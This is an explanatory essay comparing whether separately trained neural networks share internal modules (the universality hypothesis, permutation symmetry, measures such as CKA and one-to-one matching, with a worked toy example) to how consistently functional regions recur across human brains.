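# Whether independently trained neural networks develop the same internal modules, as human brains appear to develop the same regions

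## What counts as the same module in two networks or two brains

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives useful answers. Nobody designs its inner workings by hand, but researchers who look inside a trained network often find parts that seem to do a definite job, such as a group of units that respond to curves in a picture. Would a second network, trained separately, contain the same parts? Neuroscience has an older version of this question, and part of the answer is known. Human brains have broadly the same functional regions, although the exact borders and fine wiring differ from person to person.

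Much of interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, depends on whether independently trained networks develop the same parts. Analyzing a network is slow. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the inner parts of image-recognition networks, drew on thousands of hours of work on individual neurons. Findings about one model may hold for the next if the parts recur, but otherwise researchers have to start over with every new model. Whether the parts recur depends on what "the same part" means, and the phrase has several reasonable definitions that give different answers in practice.

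### Units, layers, training runs and modules

The smallest part is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out is the unit's activity. Units sit in layers: those in the first layer read the input (the brightness of pixels, say), those in each later layer read the activities of the layer before, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are the hidden layers. For a network with one hidden layer, the whole computation fits on a line:

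$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden units, $W_2$ holds the weights out of them, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, applied to each unit separately. The representation of an input in a set of units is the pattern of activity it evokes across them. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also have attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

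Training starts from random weights. The computer feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this with new examples for many thousands of steps. Researchers often call one such training run a seed, after the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs may differ only in that number. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes any trained model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, so "another network" can mean a change in any of these. A finding might carry over to a new seed but fail on a new architecture. If a part does not reappear when only the seed changes, it is unlikely to reappear under broader changes.

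A module is a set of units that does one kind of work, such that damaging it harms that work far more than other work. Other definitions can pick out different units. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes structural modules, whose units are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the network, from functional modules, which researchers identify from the units' activity. The two may not coincide. The paper cites earlier work in which even extremely sparse connections between two halves of a network did not always keep their information separate.

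Functional modules are ambiguous as well. Lange and colleagues trained simple networks and clustered the hidden units of each layer, first by how the units responded to differences in the input, then by how changes in the units affected the output. Different input-based methods mostly produced similar clusters, as did different output-based methods, but the input-based clusters had little in common with the output-based ones. Units that respond to the same inputs may affect the output differently, so anyone who reports a shared module has to say which kind of grouping they mean. The definition by damage groups units by their effect on the output.

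### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, either a single unit or a weighted combination of units, that responds to some property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

The 2020 paper "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents as speculation its claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It cites Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which was badly wrong, as a model for stating a bold claim that might be false. The paper describes its evidence as anecdotal, since it rests on detectors for curves and a few other simple features seen in image networks of several different designs. It also warns that units can correlate strongly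 and still detect different features. For example, a unit that detects the texture of fur and a unit that detects the bodies of dogs will be active on many of the same pictures. High correlation between units in two networks is therefore suggestive evidence at best that they detect the same feature.

How to do the research depends on how far the hypothesis holds. If it holds in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could look for in one model after another. If it is mostly false, they write, researchers would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allow for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

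*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the solutions, but any given model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of finite groups. One such group is the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the single one that has the same effect as both in succession. The networks solved this by turning each reordering into a matrix, multiplying the two matrices and reading the answer off the product. Several basic families of matrices multiply in the same way that the reorderings combine, and a network can use any selection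 of them. The researchers found the same method across different groups and architectures, but the networks differed in which families they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Someone who had taken apart one of these networks would know in outline how the next one worked but could be wrong about which families it used.

Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality is true, careful study of small models will help researchers understand large ones, but if it is false, the field should shift towards automated methods that work directly on the models people care about. Trott argues that the question would still matter if such methods could analyse every model afresh, because researchers would then have descriptions of a great many circuits and would need a way to say in what respects any two of them match.

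### Position in a layer and position in a brain

The obvious way to compare two networks is to hold unit 17 in the third layer of one against unit 17 in the third layer of the other. Permutation symmetry defeats it. Take two hidden units and exchange them, moving the weights into each unit and the weights out of it along with the unit. Every unit in the next layer still receives the same total, so the output stays the same for every possible input. In symbols, with $P$ as a matrix that reorders the hidden units:

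$$W_2 P^{-1}\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{-1} P\,\sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately and in the same way, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, credits this one to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and nothing in the task favours any of them, so a unit's number, such as 17, is an arbitrary label.

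Trott notes that an attention head's number within its layer is also arbitrary in a standard transformer, even between models with the same architecture and training data. The order of the layers is not arbitrary, because the third layer takes the second layer's output as its input, so a layer's depth can be meaningful.

Like permutation, rescaling can change a network's weights without changing its output. If you double all the weights into a ReLU unit and halve all the weights out of it, the unit's activity doubles but the network still computes the same thing. The raw size of a unit's activity is therefore partly arbitrary too. A purely linear network, one without $\sigma$, allows far more changes. Zhao and colleagues describe how its outgoing weights can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units, so there is no reason to treat single units as special. Applying a nonlinear function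 to each unit separately rules out most of these changes, which is why it makes sense to ask about individual units in ordinary networks.

Neurons in a brain can't be exchanged freely, because they have physical positions. The fibres between them take up space and signals take time to travel along them, so moving a region to the other side of the head would change how much fibre it needs and when its signals arrive. Position also affects injury, since a stroke damages neighbouring tissue together. A brain's topography, meaning which function sits where, is therefore a physical fact, and its recurrence from person to person needs explaining. The units within a standard network layer have no topography to compare, although Trott mentions that some experimental transformers give their parts a spatial layout. For standard networks, "the same regions" must therefore mean something other than the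 same locations.

### Five ways in which two parts can correspond

Trott took his cue from neurophysiology, where researchers match cells across animals by the genes they express, their connections, the timing of their activity and the job they appear to do. He lists five respects in which a part of one model may correspond to a part of another:

1. Function: both parts do the same job, wherever they are.
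2. Position: both sit at a similar place in the model. The place may be absolute (always the third layer) or relative (about halfway through the layers).
3. Development: both appear at a similar point in training, for instance after the model has read two billion tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a language model takes in text.
4. Relation: both interact with other parts in the same way. One example would be a head that always sits in the layer just after a head of some other type.
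5. Configuration: both occupy a similar region in the space of weights or of activity.

Induction heads score well on most of these criteria. An induction head helps a language model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the odds of the token that followed it. It works with another head that attends to the preceding token. Drawing on earlier studies, Trott notes that induction heads appear in models of various sizes, develop similarly during training, have the same relationship to their partner heads and tend to be at similar relative depths.

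Two circuits can meet some of these five conditions without meeting the others. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at consistent times but in much less consistent locations. Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, probably the only strictly necessary condition, and the other four as further evidence. That seems right for a question about networks in general. But a researcher who wants to find a known part in a new model also needs to know where to look and when, which they can't learn from shared function alone.

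### Four ways to measure alignment

Most comparisons between networks, or between a network and a brain, measure how similar two whole patterns of activity are, without identifying parts. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes such comparisons in a common framework consisting of two systems, a set of measurements from each, and a function that turns the two sets into a score. In practice, researchers present the same $n$ stimuli to both systems and record the activities in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row for each stimulus and one column for each unit. A unit may be an artificial neuron, a biological neuron or a small volume of brain tissue in a scan. Alignment measures differ in which changes to $X$ or $Y$ leave the score unchanged.

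The first measure starts from distances between stimuli. If $r_i$ is the row of activities that stimulus $i$ evokes, the distance between stimuli $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (r_{ik} - r_{jk})^2}$$

where the sum runs over the units. All these distances together form an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, the representational geometry of the system, and one can compare two systems by correlating the entries of their matrices. The units themselves have dropped out. That is convenient, because a scan with a few hundred measurement points and a layer with thousands of units both yield a matrix of the same size. It also means that any reordering, rotation or reflection of the activity leaves the matrix untouched. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show what the matrix does retain: provided that the noise is equally strong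 in all directions, it determines how well an observer could tell any of the stimuli apart from the activity.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, condenses the comparison into one formula. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. After subtracting from each column its own mean, one computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

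The table $Y^{\top}X$ has one entry for every pair of units, one from each system, and the entry is large if the two rise and fall together across the stimuli. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The numerator is algebraically equal to a comparison of the two matrices of similarities between stimuli, so CKA is closely related to the distance method. CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, but it is sensitive to stretching, which makes activity larger along some directions than others. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity by observing that networks from different random starts tend to share the directions along which their activity varies most. A score that ignored stretching would be the same whether two networks agreed only in those directions or only in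 directions along which activity varies little.

Linear prediction is more lenient. One tries to reconstruct every unit of $X$ as a weighted sum of the units of $Y$, with the best weights $B$ that one can find, and reports the share of the variation that the reconstruction captures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

Any invertible mixing or stretching of $Y$ leaves this score unchanged, because $B$ can compensate for it. The score depends on the direction of prediction, since $Y$ may predict $X$ well while $X$ predicts $Y$ badly. If $Y$ has as many independent units as there are stimuli, the fit is perfect whatever those units represent. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure unchanged by such transformations has this weakness. Researchers guard against it by fitting $B$ on some stimuli and scoring it on others.

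One-to-one matching is the strictest of the four, and the only one that looks at individual units. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the columns of $X$ and $Y$, each with its mean subtracted and scaled to length one, so that $u_i^{\top} v_j$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of the first system and unit $j$ of the second. For two systems of $N$ units each, the score is the average correlation under the best possible pairing $\pi$:

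$$s(X,Y) = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\top} v_{\pi(i)}$$

Even small layers have an enormous number of possible pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly. Reordering the units does not affect the score, as permutation symmetry requires. Changing a single unit's baseline or scale does not affect it either, because the score uses correlations, but a rotation will usually lower it.

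The formula needs equal numbers of units. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends it to unequal numbers using the theory of transport. Each system gets the same total weight, and a unit may split its share among several partners in the other system. The soft match is the way of splitting the weight that makes partners respond as alike as possible overall. A simpler method would match each unit of $X$ to the most similar unit in $Y$, even if many units of $X$ share the same match. Khosla and Williams reject it because a layer with very many units then looks similar to almost everything. This is one of several ways in which size can inflate a similarity score.

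Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, arrange measures of this kind from flexible to strict. A high score for linear prediction is evidence of shared information content, a high score under the best rotation of shared geometry, and a high score under one-to-one matching of a shared form at the level of single units. Every reordering of units is a kind of rotation, and every rotation is a kind of linear map. Agreement under a stricter measure therefore implies agreement under the more flexible ones, but not the reverse.

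### Three small networks

An example with two hidden units and four stimuli shows this. Stimulus 1 is a circle that is not red, stimulus 2 is red but not a circle, stimulus 3 is a red circle, and stimulus 4 is neither red nor a circle. In network A, the first unit is active for circles and the second for red things. Network B is A with the two units swapped. Network C is A with its axes rotated by 45 degrees. Its first unit carries the sum of A's two activities, and its second unit carries A's second activity minus its first, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

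| Stimulus | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (circle, not red) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 2 (red, not a circle) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 (red circle) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 4 (neither) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The distances between stimuli are identical in all three networks. Stimuli 1 and 2 are 1.41 apart, as are stimuli 3 and 4, and every other pair is 1 apart. The networks can also give identical answers, because the layer after C can recover the activities of A's units. Adding C's two activities and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives A's second unit, and subtracting C's second activity from its first and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives A's first unit. Neither the answers nor the matrix of distances would then distinguish A from C.

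The four measures give the scores below. The last row shows the effect of stretching by comparing A with a copy of itself whose first unit responds three times as strongly.

| Comparison | Correlation of distances | CKA | Linear prediction | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A with C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A with A, first unit tripled | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |

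Only one-to-one matching distinguishes A from C. Its score is 0.71, far from zero, even though no unit in C does what a unit in A does, so a matching score needs a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues obtain one by randomly rotating the activity of one network and matching again.

Ablation means setting the activity of chosen units to zero, or to some other stand-in value, and observing which abilities suffer. With its second unit ablated, A responds to stimulus 1 as it does to stimulus 3, and to stimulus 2 as it does to stimulus 4. It can then only guess whether a stimulus is red, and is right half the time, but it judges shape as well as before. A's second unit was therefore a colour module. Ablating the second unit of B destroys its judgement of shape and spares colour, because B's colour module is its first unit.

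Removing the second unit from C has a different kind of effect. The remaining unit's response is 0.71 to stimuli 1 and 2, 1.41 to stimulus 3 and 0 to stimulus 4, so the network can no longer distinguish stimuli 1 and 2 from each other. On questions about colour, it gets stimuli 3 and 4 right and has to guess on the other two, so it averages three correct answers in four. It does equally well on shape. Removing the first unit instead makes stimuli 3 and 4 indistinguishable and again harms both abilities equally. C holds all the information that A holds, in the same geometry, but has no separate module for colour or shape.

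Equal geometry does not establish that two networks or two brains have the same modules. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the general argument. Rotating a whole set of activity patterns preserves every distance between them but usually turns each neuron's responses into a mixture of the old ones. We therefore cannot tell from the distances whether a distinction between stimuli rests on a few selective neurons or is spread over many. Evidence about modules has to come from unit-by-unit matching or from the effects of damage.

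How often real networks differ as A and C do is an empirical question, but there is some reason to expect it happens less often than the algebra permits. C's second unit must have a negative value for stimulus 1, which a ReLU unit cannot output. The nonlinear function may make training favor some sets of axes over others, in which case separately trained networks could end up with matching units even though the geometry doesn't require it.

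Two networks can also compute the same function with different geometries. Adding a second copy of A's first unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the output unchanged for every input, but increases the distance between stimuli 1 and 4 from 1 to 1.41. The distance between 1 and 3 doesn't change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of output-preserving changes affects the activity only by adding, duplicating and rescaling units. These operations are enough to make a comparison of geometries very misleading. Starting from small networks trained to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, Theiss and colleagues built larger ones that compute exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated geometries. They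 also found networks that compute different functions with highly correlated geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had already shown analytically that both can happen in two-layer linear networks.

Both groups also found conditions that remove this freedom. Braun and colleagues show that a network must use task-specific representations if its output has to withstand random changes to its weights. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function leaves only one geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. If ordinary training also favors robustness or small weights, two networks may come to share a geometry because solutions with these properties are alike, even though the task allows many others.

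## Functional regions compared across human brains

Functional regions have physical locations in the brain, so researchers can compare both which regions two people have and where those regions are. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue two or three millimetres across that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel is therefore far coarser than a single unit in an artificial network.

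Brains also differ in size and folding, so researchers warp each scan onto a standard template, where a set of coordinates refers to roughly the same anatomical spot in everyone. For years, they usually then averaged people's activity at each coordinate. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same voxel on the template may belong to the language network in one person and to a different network in another, so averaging blurs the two together. To find out how alike people are, researchers have to map each person's networks before comparing them.

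### Finding a region in one person

A functional localizer is a short task used to locate a brain region in each person separately. *Individual-specific precision neuroimaging of learning-related plasticity* (2025) gives the example of finger tapping, which locates the hand area in a person's motor cortex. Usually the task has two conditions that differ in one mental process and are otherwise as similar as possible. Voxels that respond more strongly to the first condition than the second are candidates for the region.

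Most of Lipkin and colleagues' participants did a language localizer in which they read sentences in some blocks and strings of made-up words in others. The words appeared one at a time for 450 milliseconds each, and participants pressed a button at the end of each sentence or string. Both conditions involve looking at letters and pressing buttons, so the difference in brain activity between them excludes activity from vision and movement and leaves activity specific to meaningful, grammatical language. The task takes two runs of about six minutes each. Versions in which people listen to speech identify the same network.

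The resulting map is fairly stable within a person. Lipkin and colleagues made one map from the odd-numbered runs and another from the even-numbered runs, and in the left hemisphere the two correlated at about 0.75 (reported as 0.98 on a transformed scale). That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers dropped sessions with negative correlations and, for people with several sessions, kept the most consistent one.

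In resting-state mapping, a person lies in the scanner without performing a task, and researchers group together tissue whose activity rises and falls in step. Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, correlated activity at each of 91,282 points in a brain with activity at every other point. They divided the points into networks in several ways. One algorithm, Infomap, simulates a random walk along the strong correlations and identifies networks as sets of points within which the walk tends to stay. Another, template matching, starts with a list of networks known from earlier groups of people and assigns each point to the network whose typical correlations most resemble its own.

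Template matching begins with a list of networks, which could bias it toward finding them. Infomap produced nearly the same result without such a list. For a network in the frontal and parietal lobes, both methods mapped how often each point belonged to the network, and the two maps correlated at 0.95.

Localizers and resting-state mapping also agree, at least for language. In *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*, Braga, DiNicola and colleagues (2020) used resting activity to find a candidate language network in individual people. Lipkin and colleagues report that it corresponds closely to the network identified by the reading task. This agreement is reassuring because localizers measure what brain tissue responds to, while resting-state mapping measures which areas fluctuate together.

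### The face area and four networks

The best-known region found with a localizer is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues described it in 1997. Nearby patches respond most strongly to bodies, written words or scenes, and the scene patch is called the place area.

Other functions depend on several distant patches that work together as a network. The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres, becomes more active when almost any task gets harder, such as arithmetic, a logic puzzle or holding a list of digits in mind. Its localizer compares a hard version of a task with an easy one. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what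 others believe or want, and its standard localizer compares stories about a person's false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. To find the network for physical events, researchers show people an unstable tower of blocks and compare brain activity when they judge which way it will fall with activity when they judge the blocks' colours. Researchers have since looked for counterparts of these four networks inside language models.

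A localizer shows a difference in activity, which is weaker evidence for a module than the effects of damage. For the language and multiple-demand systems, there is also evidence from damage. Lipkin and colleagues cite Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), who found that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, depends on the multiple-demand system and not on the language system. The difference in activity also persists when the task changes. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report that the language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks.

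### How closely individual maps agree

Lipkin and colleagues measured how closely language regions align across people by overlaying the language maps of 806 people. In each person, they marked the 10% of voxels across the whole brain with the strongest preference for language. They then calculated the percentage of people in whom each location on the template was marked. If the marked voxels fell at random, this would be about 10% everywhere. The highest percentage was 82% in the left hemisphere and 64% in the right.

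The language network sits in much the same place in most people, but no location on the template belonged to it in everyone. Some of the mismatch comes from warping each brain to fit the template. When the researchers used a template that follows the folded surface of the cortex, which lines people up better, the largest share of people with the network at the same location rose to 90% in the left hemisphere and 80% in the right. These figures don't show how much further a perfect alignment would raise them.

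The maps also differ in extent. Lipkin and colleagues counted how many voxels in the usual language areas passed a fixed statistical threshold. In the left hemisphere, the middle half of participants had about 1,200 to 2,600 such voxels, and the extremes were 0 and 4,887. Sleepiness and head movement weaken the signal, so a very low count may not mean a small language network, and a count of zero almost certainly doesn't mean that in a healthy adult who reads English.

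In the last group of five people that Braga and colleagues mapped individually, everyone had prominent language regions in the same four zones of the left frontal and temporal lobes, as well as regions in two further zones. A smaller region in the middle of the cingulate cortex appeared in four of the five people, and three other small regions appeared in three people each. A more sensitive analysis found hints of some of the missing regions. The large regions recur in nearly every individual, but it is hard to tell whether the small ones are really absent in some people or just too faint to detect.

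Hermosillo and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, building an atlas of 53,273 individual network maps from more than 9,900 people, many of them children aged nine or ten. To check that the maps describe individuals, they took ten children with unusually good data, mapped each child twice from separate halves of the recording, and compared the maps using normalised mutual information. This score is 0 if one map doesn't help predict the other and 1 if the two are identical. Two maps of the same child scored 0.42 on average with template matching, significantly more than maps of different children. But 0.42 is well short of 1, so with ten minutes of data per map, a good part of the apparent difference between two people must be noise. They note that a precise map of one brain may take 40 to 60 minutes of data.

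For the same atlas, Hermosillo and colleagues also split their sample into two groups of about 3,000 children and calculated, for each group, the probability that a given point belongs to a given network. For the network in the frontal and parietal lobes, the two probability maps correlated at 0.9996. The spread of maps across a population is therefore almost perfectly repeatable, but each child's map is idiosyncratic, so a prediction of a new child's map from these probabilities would still be wrong at many points.

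The number of regions people share depends partly on which atlas is used to draw the boundaries. *The Extended Language Network* (2026) used localizers to find language-selective tissue in each person, then checked which areas of some standard atlases contained it. It found 20 of 72 areas in one atlas and 42 of 96 in another. Researchers also disagree about what to call some networks. For *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (2023), Uddin, Betzel and colleagues showed brain-imaging researchers pictures of networks and asked them to name each one. Respondents largely agreed on three: the network for touch and movement, the visual network, and the default network, which is more active at rest than during most tasks. The pictures they disagreed about most included those most often labeled "language network" or "fronto-parietal network". Only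 77 people finished the survey, and researchers who disagree about a label may still agree about the tissue, but the disagreement makes it harder to check claims that two studies found "the same network".

### Sensory cortex and association cortex

Human brains differ more from person to person in some regions than in others. Primary sensory cortex receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin by a short route and keeps their spatial order. For example, neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points of tissue. Association cortex, which takes up much of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, combines information from many sources. *Individual differences in the language task-evoked and resting-state functional networks* (2023) found that association areas varied more between people than primary sensory areas did, both during a language task and at rest. Doing the same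 task made people's networks more alike but did not remove the differences.

Everyone has an ordered map of the hand in roughly the same strip of cortex, but a position on the template is a poor guide to which fingertip the tissue there represents. *Bayesian Semiparametric Hidden Markov Random Partition Fields for Factor Collapse on Graphs* (2026), a statistical paper about maps of the fingertips, notes that even after researchers align two brains, the tissue for the right index fingertip in one person may not overlap at all with the tissue for the same fingertip in the other. Within one person, the regions for different fingertips may overlap heavily.

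Genes account for some of this. *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex* found that the maps of the visual field in early visual areas are more alike in identical twins than in fraternal twins. The shape of the cortex may matter too. *Intrinsic cortical geometry is associated with individual differences in local functional organization* (2026) reports that differences in shape correlate with differences in functional layout, mainly in the zones between sensory and association cortex. The paper states that this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

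But brains with the same genes still differ. Bergmann, Gofman and colleagues (2020), in *Individual variability in functional connectivity architecture of the mouse brain*, scanned 16 genetically identical mice six times each and compared their patterns of correlation between 86 cortical regions. Comparing genetically identical animals is about as close as biology comes to training the same network from several seeds. Patterns from different mice were very similar, with an average correlation of about 0.72, but patterns from two sets of scans of the same mouse were more similar, at about 0.79. This difference was enough to identify a mouse in the group from its scans about two times in three. In an earlier study of humans, the rate was above 90%.

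In humans, association cortex varies more between individuals than sensory cortex does, but Bergmann and colleagues found no sign of this in mice. The pattern is therefore not a general rule for mammals. The human areas that vary most also expanded greatly during evolution, so the pattern may be related to that expansion, though a mouse study can't test this.

### Different layouts, similar geometries

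Two people whose maps differ may still have much the same underlying representations. Some evidence for this comes from hyperalignment, in which researchers show people the same film and compute a transformation for each person that aligns their activity patterns with everyone else's. They can then use these transformations to predict where a new person's face-selective tissue will be from other people's localizer results. *Hyperalignment*, a review of the method, reports that in several parts of visual cortex these predictions correlated above 0.80 with the map from the person's own localizer. An individual layout that looks arbitrary on the template is therefore largely predictable from how the tissue responds to a film.

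Petre, Lindquist and Wager compared layout and representational geometry directly in several versions of one project. In a 2024 conference abstract, *Representational geometry, not topography, best characterizes human neural activity in transmodal brain areas*, they argued that geometry describes association cortex better than layout does. Their 2025 abstract, *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies*, explains the method used in the later work. The data came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Participants gambled, moved parts of their bodies, held things in memory, matched shapes and judged social and emotional scenes, which gave 23 distinct responses per person. The researchers formed 207 pairs of unrelated people (414 in all) and divided each brain into 518 regions.

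Every region in every pair received two scores. For the layout score, let $a$ and $b$ be the two people's patterns of activity in a region during the same task, with the voxels in template order. Their similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

and the layout score is the average of this over the tasks. It drops if one person's active patch sits a little to the side of the other's. For the geometry score, which does not depend on layout, the researchers compared the two people's sets of distances between the 23 responses, 253 distances each. They calculated the distances in a way that keeps random noise from inflating them.

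Later in the cortical hierarchy, the order in which information passes from the senses to association cortex, layouts were less alike and geometries more alike. The same pattern appeared when an hour of resting-state data per person replaced the task data. In the current version, *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), Petre and colleagues add that differences in layout are associated with differences in geometry only where the tissue is under strong architectural constraints. Their main example is sensory and motor cortex, which is rich in myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. Elsewhere, differences between two people's layouts are of little use in predicting whether their geometries differ.

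This matters in practice for neuroscience, which has often treated an unusual map as a sign of unusual processing. It doesn't settle whether people share modules, because two networks can have the same geometry but different modules, as the small networks A and C do. Two people's association cortex could contain the same specialised patches in different places, or could mix functions in different ways. The localizer results favour the first possibility at the scale of whole networks, since nearly everyone has a recognisable language network. Within a region, the scores are compatible with both.

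The geometries are also rather coarse. They record, for example, how well a region distinguishes gambling from moving a foot, and two people's brains could match on that but differ in finer detail. *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* (Han and Bonner, 2025) found such differences in visual cortex while people watched films. The study split the responses into many dimensions, from those that carry most of the activity to those that carry very little, and found patterns specific to each person across the whole range. These patterns predicted differences in what people later remembered. The two findings are compatible if people share the broad geometry and differ in the many weaker dimensions, but no one has yet tested that in a single dataset.

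Petre and colleagues then asked where the similarities come from, using twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds grow up together. Suppose that genes account for a share $h^2$ of the variation in some trait and the environment that twins have in common accounts for a share $c^2$. The correlations between identical twins and between fraternal twins are then

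$$r_{\mathrm{MZ}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\mathrm{DZ}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives $h^2 = 2(r_{\mathrm{MZ}} - r_{\mathrm{DZ}})$. Whatever remains belongs to experiences the twins do not share and to measurement error.

In the 2025 abstract, Petre and colleagues reported a heritability of 0.04 for layout (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.01 for geometry (−0.02 to 0.05). They described layout as highly heritable and geometry as not heritable, which is a strong claim given that both estimates are small and their intervals overlap. Noise in the scans lowers both estimates, so the true values are probably higher. The researchers also found no role for the common early environment and concluded that people learn their geometries from general experiences that all the participants had.

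*Cortical maps diverge, representations converge along cortical hierarchy*, a first version from 2026, examined 394 twins and reported only that layouts were more heritable than geometries. The current version, also with 394 twins, keeps that result and adds that representations are sensitive to developmental environments. The earlier null result on environment no longer stands, and geometries are now described as "less heritable" rather than "not heritable". Both accounts give learning a large part in shaping geometry. In the newer one, upbringing also affects geometry, so geometries may converge partly because people's upbringings are alike in the relevant ways. Twin studies can only use the variation among ordinary families, whereas sensory deprivation and the loss of a hemisphere change development far more drastically.

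### Discrete regions, gradients and mixed populations

All these comparisons assume that the cortex has regions to compare, which some neuroscientists doubt. Earl Miller of MIT told MIT News in 2018 that "the cortex is not modular." He and his colleagues had recorded from six cortical regions while animals sorted what they saw into categories. Each region had its own general tendency, but activity related to the categories was spread widely, and the regions fell along a continuum from sensory processing to categorisation. *Multitask representations in the human cortex* (Ito and Murray, 2022) likewise describes gradual change along the cortex, in people who each did 26 tasks.

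The largest test at the level of single neurons comes from mice. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions, using public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory consortium. The mice saw an image on one side of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables that described each moment of the task, including the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the wheel's speed and whether the mouse was licking. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers.

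If a region consists of specialised groups of neurons, these profiles should form clusters. A clustering algorithm will divide any data into groups, even data with no structure, so the researchers measured how well separated the groups were and did the same for artificial data with the same averages and correlations but no clusters. Within single regions, the groups were better separated in the real data than in the artificial data only in a few primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, the profiles varied continuously.

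Across the whole cortex, however, neurons did form clusters that followed the regions, and regions with stronger anatomical connections had more similar average profiles (a correlation of 0.45). When *Nature* published the work in 2026, Columbia's Zuckerman Institute said that the team could tell with surprising accuracy which part of the brain a neuron came from based on its responses. Posani compared the result to a map of voters, where some areas clearly vote one way when seen from a distance but opinions are mixed close up. The recordings came from about 150 sessions with many different mice, so these regional tendencies probably recur from animal to animal, even though the neurons within a region don't fall into types.

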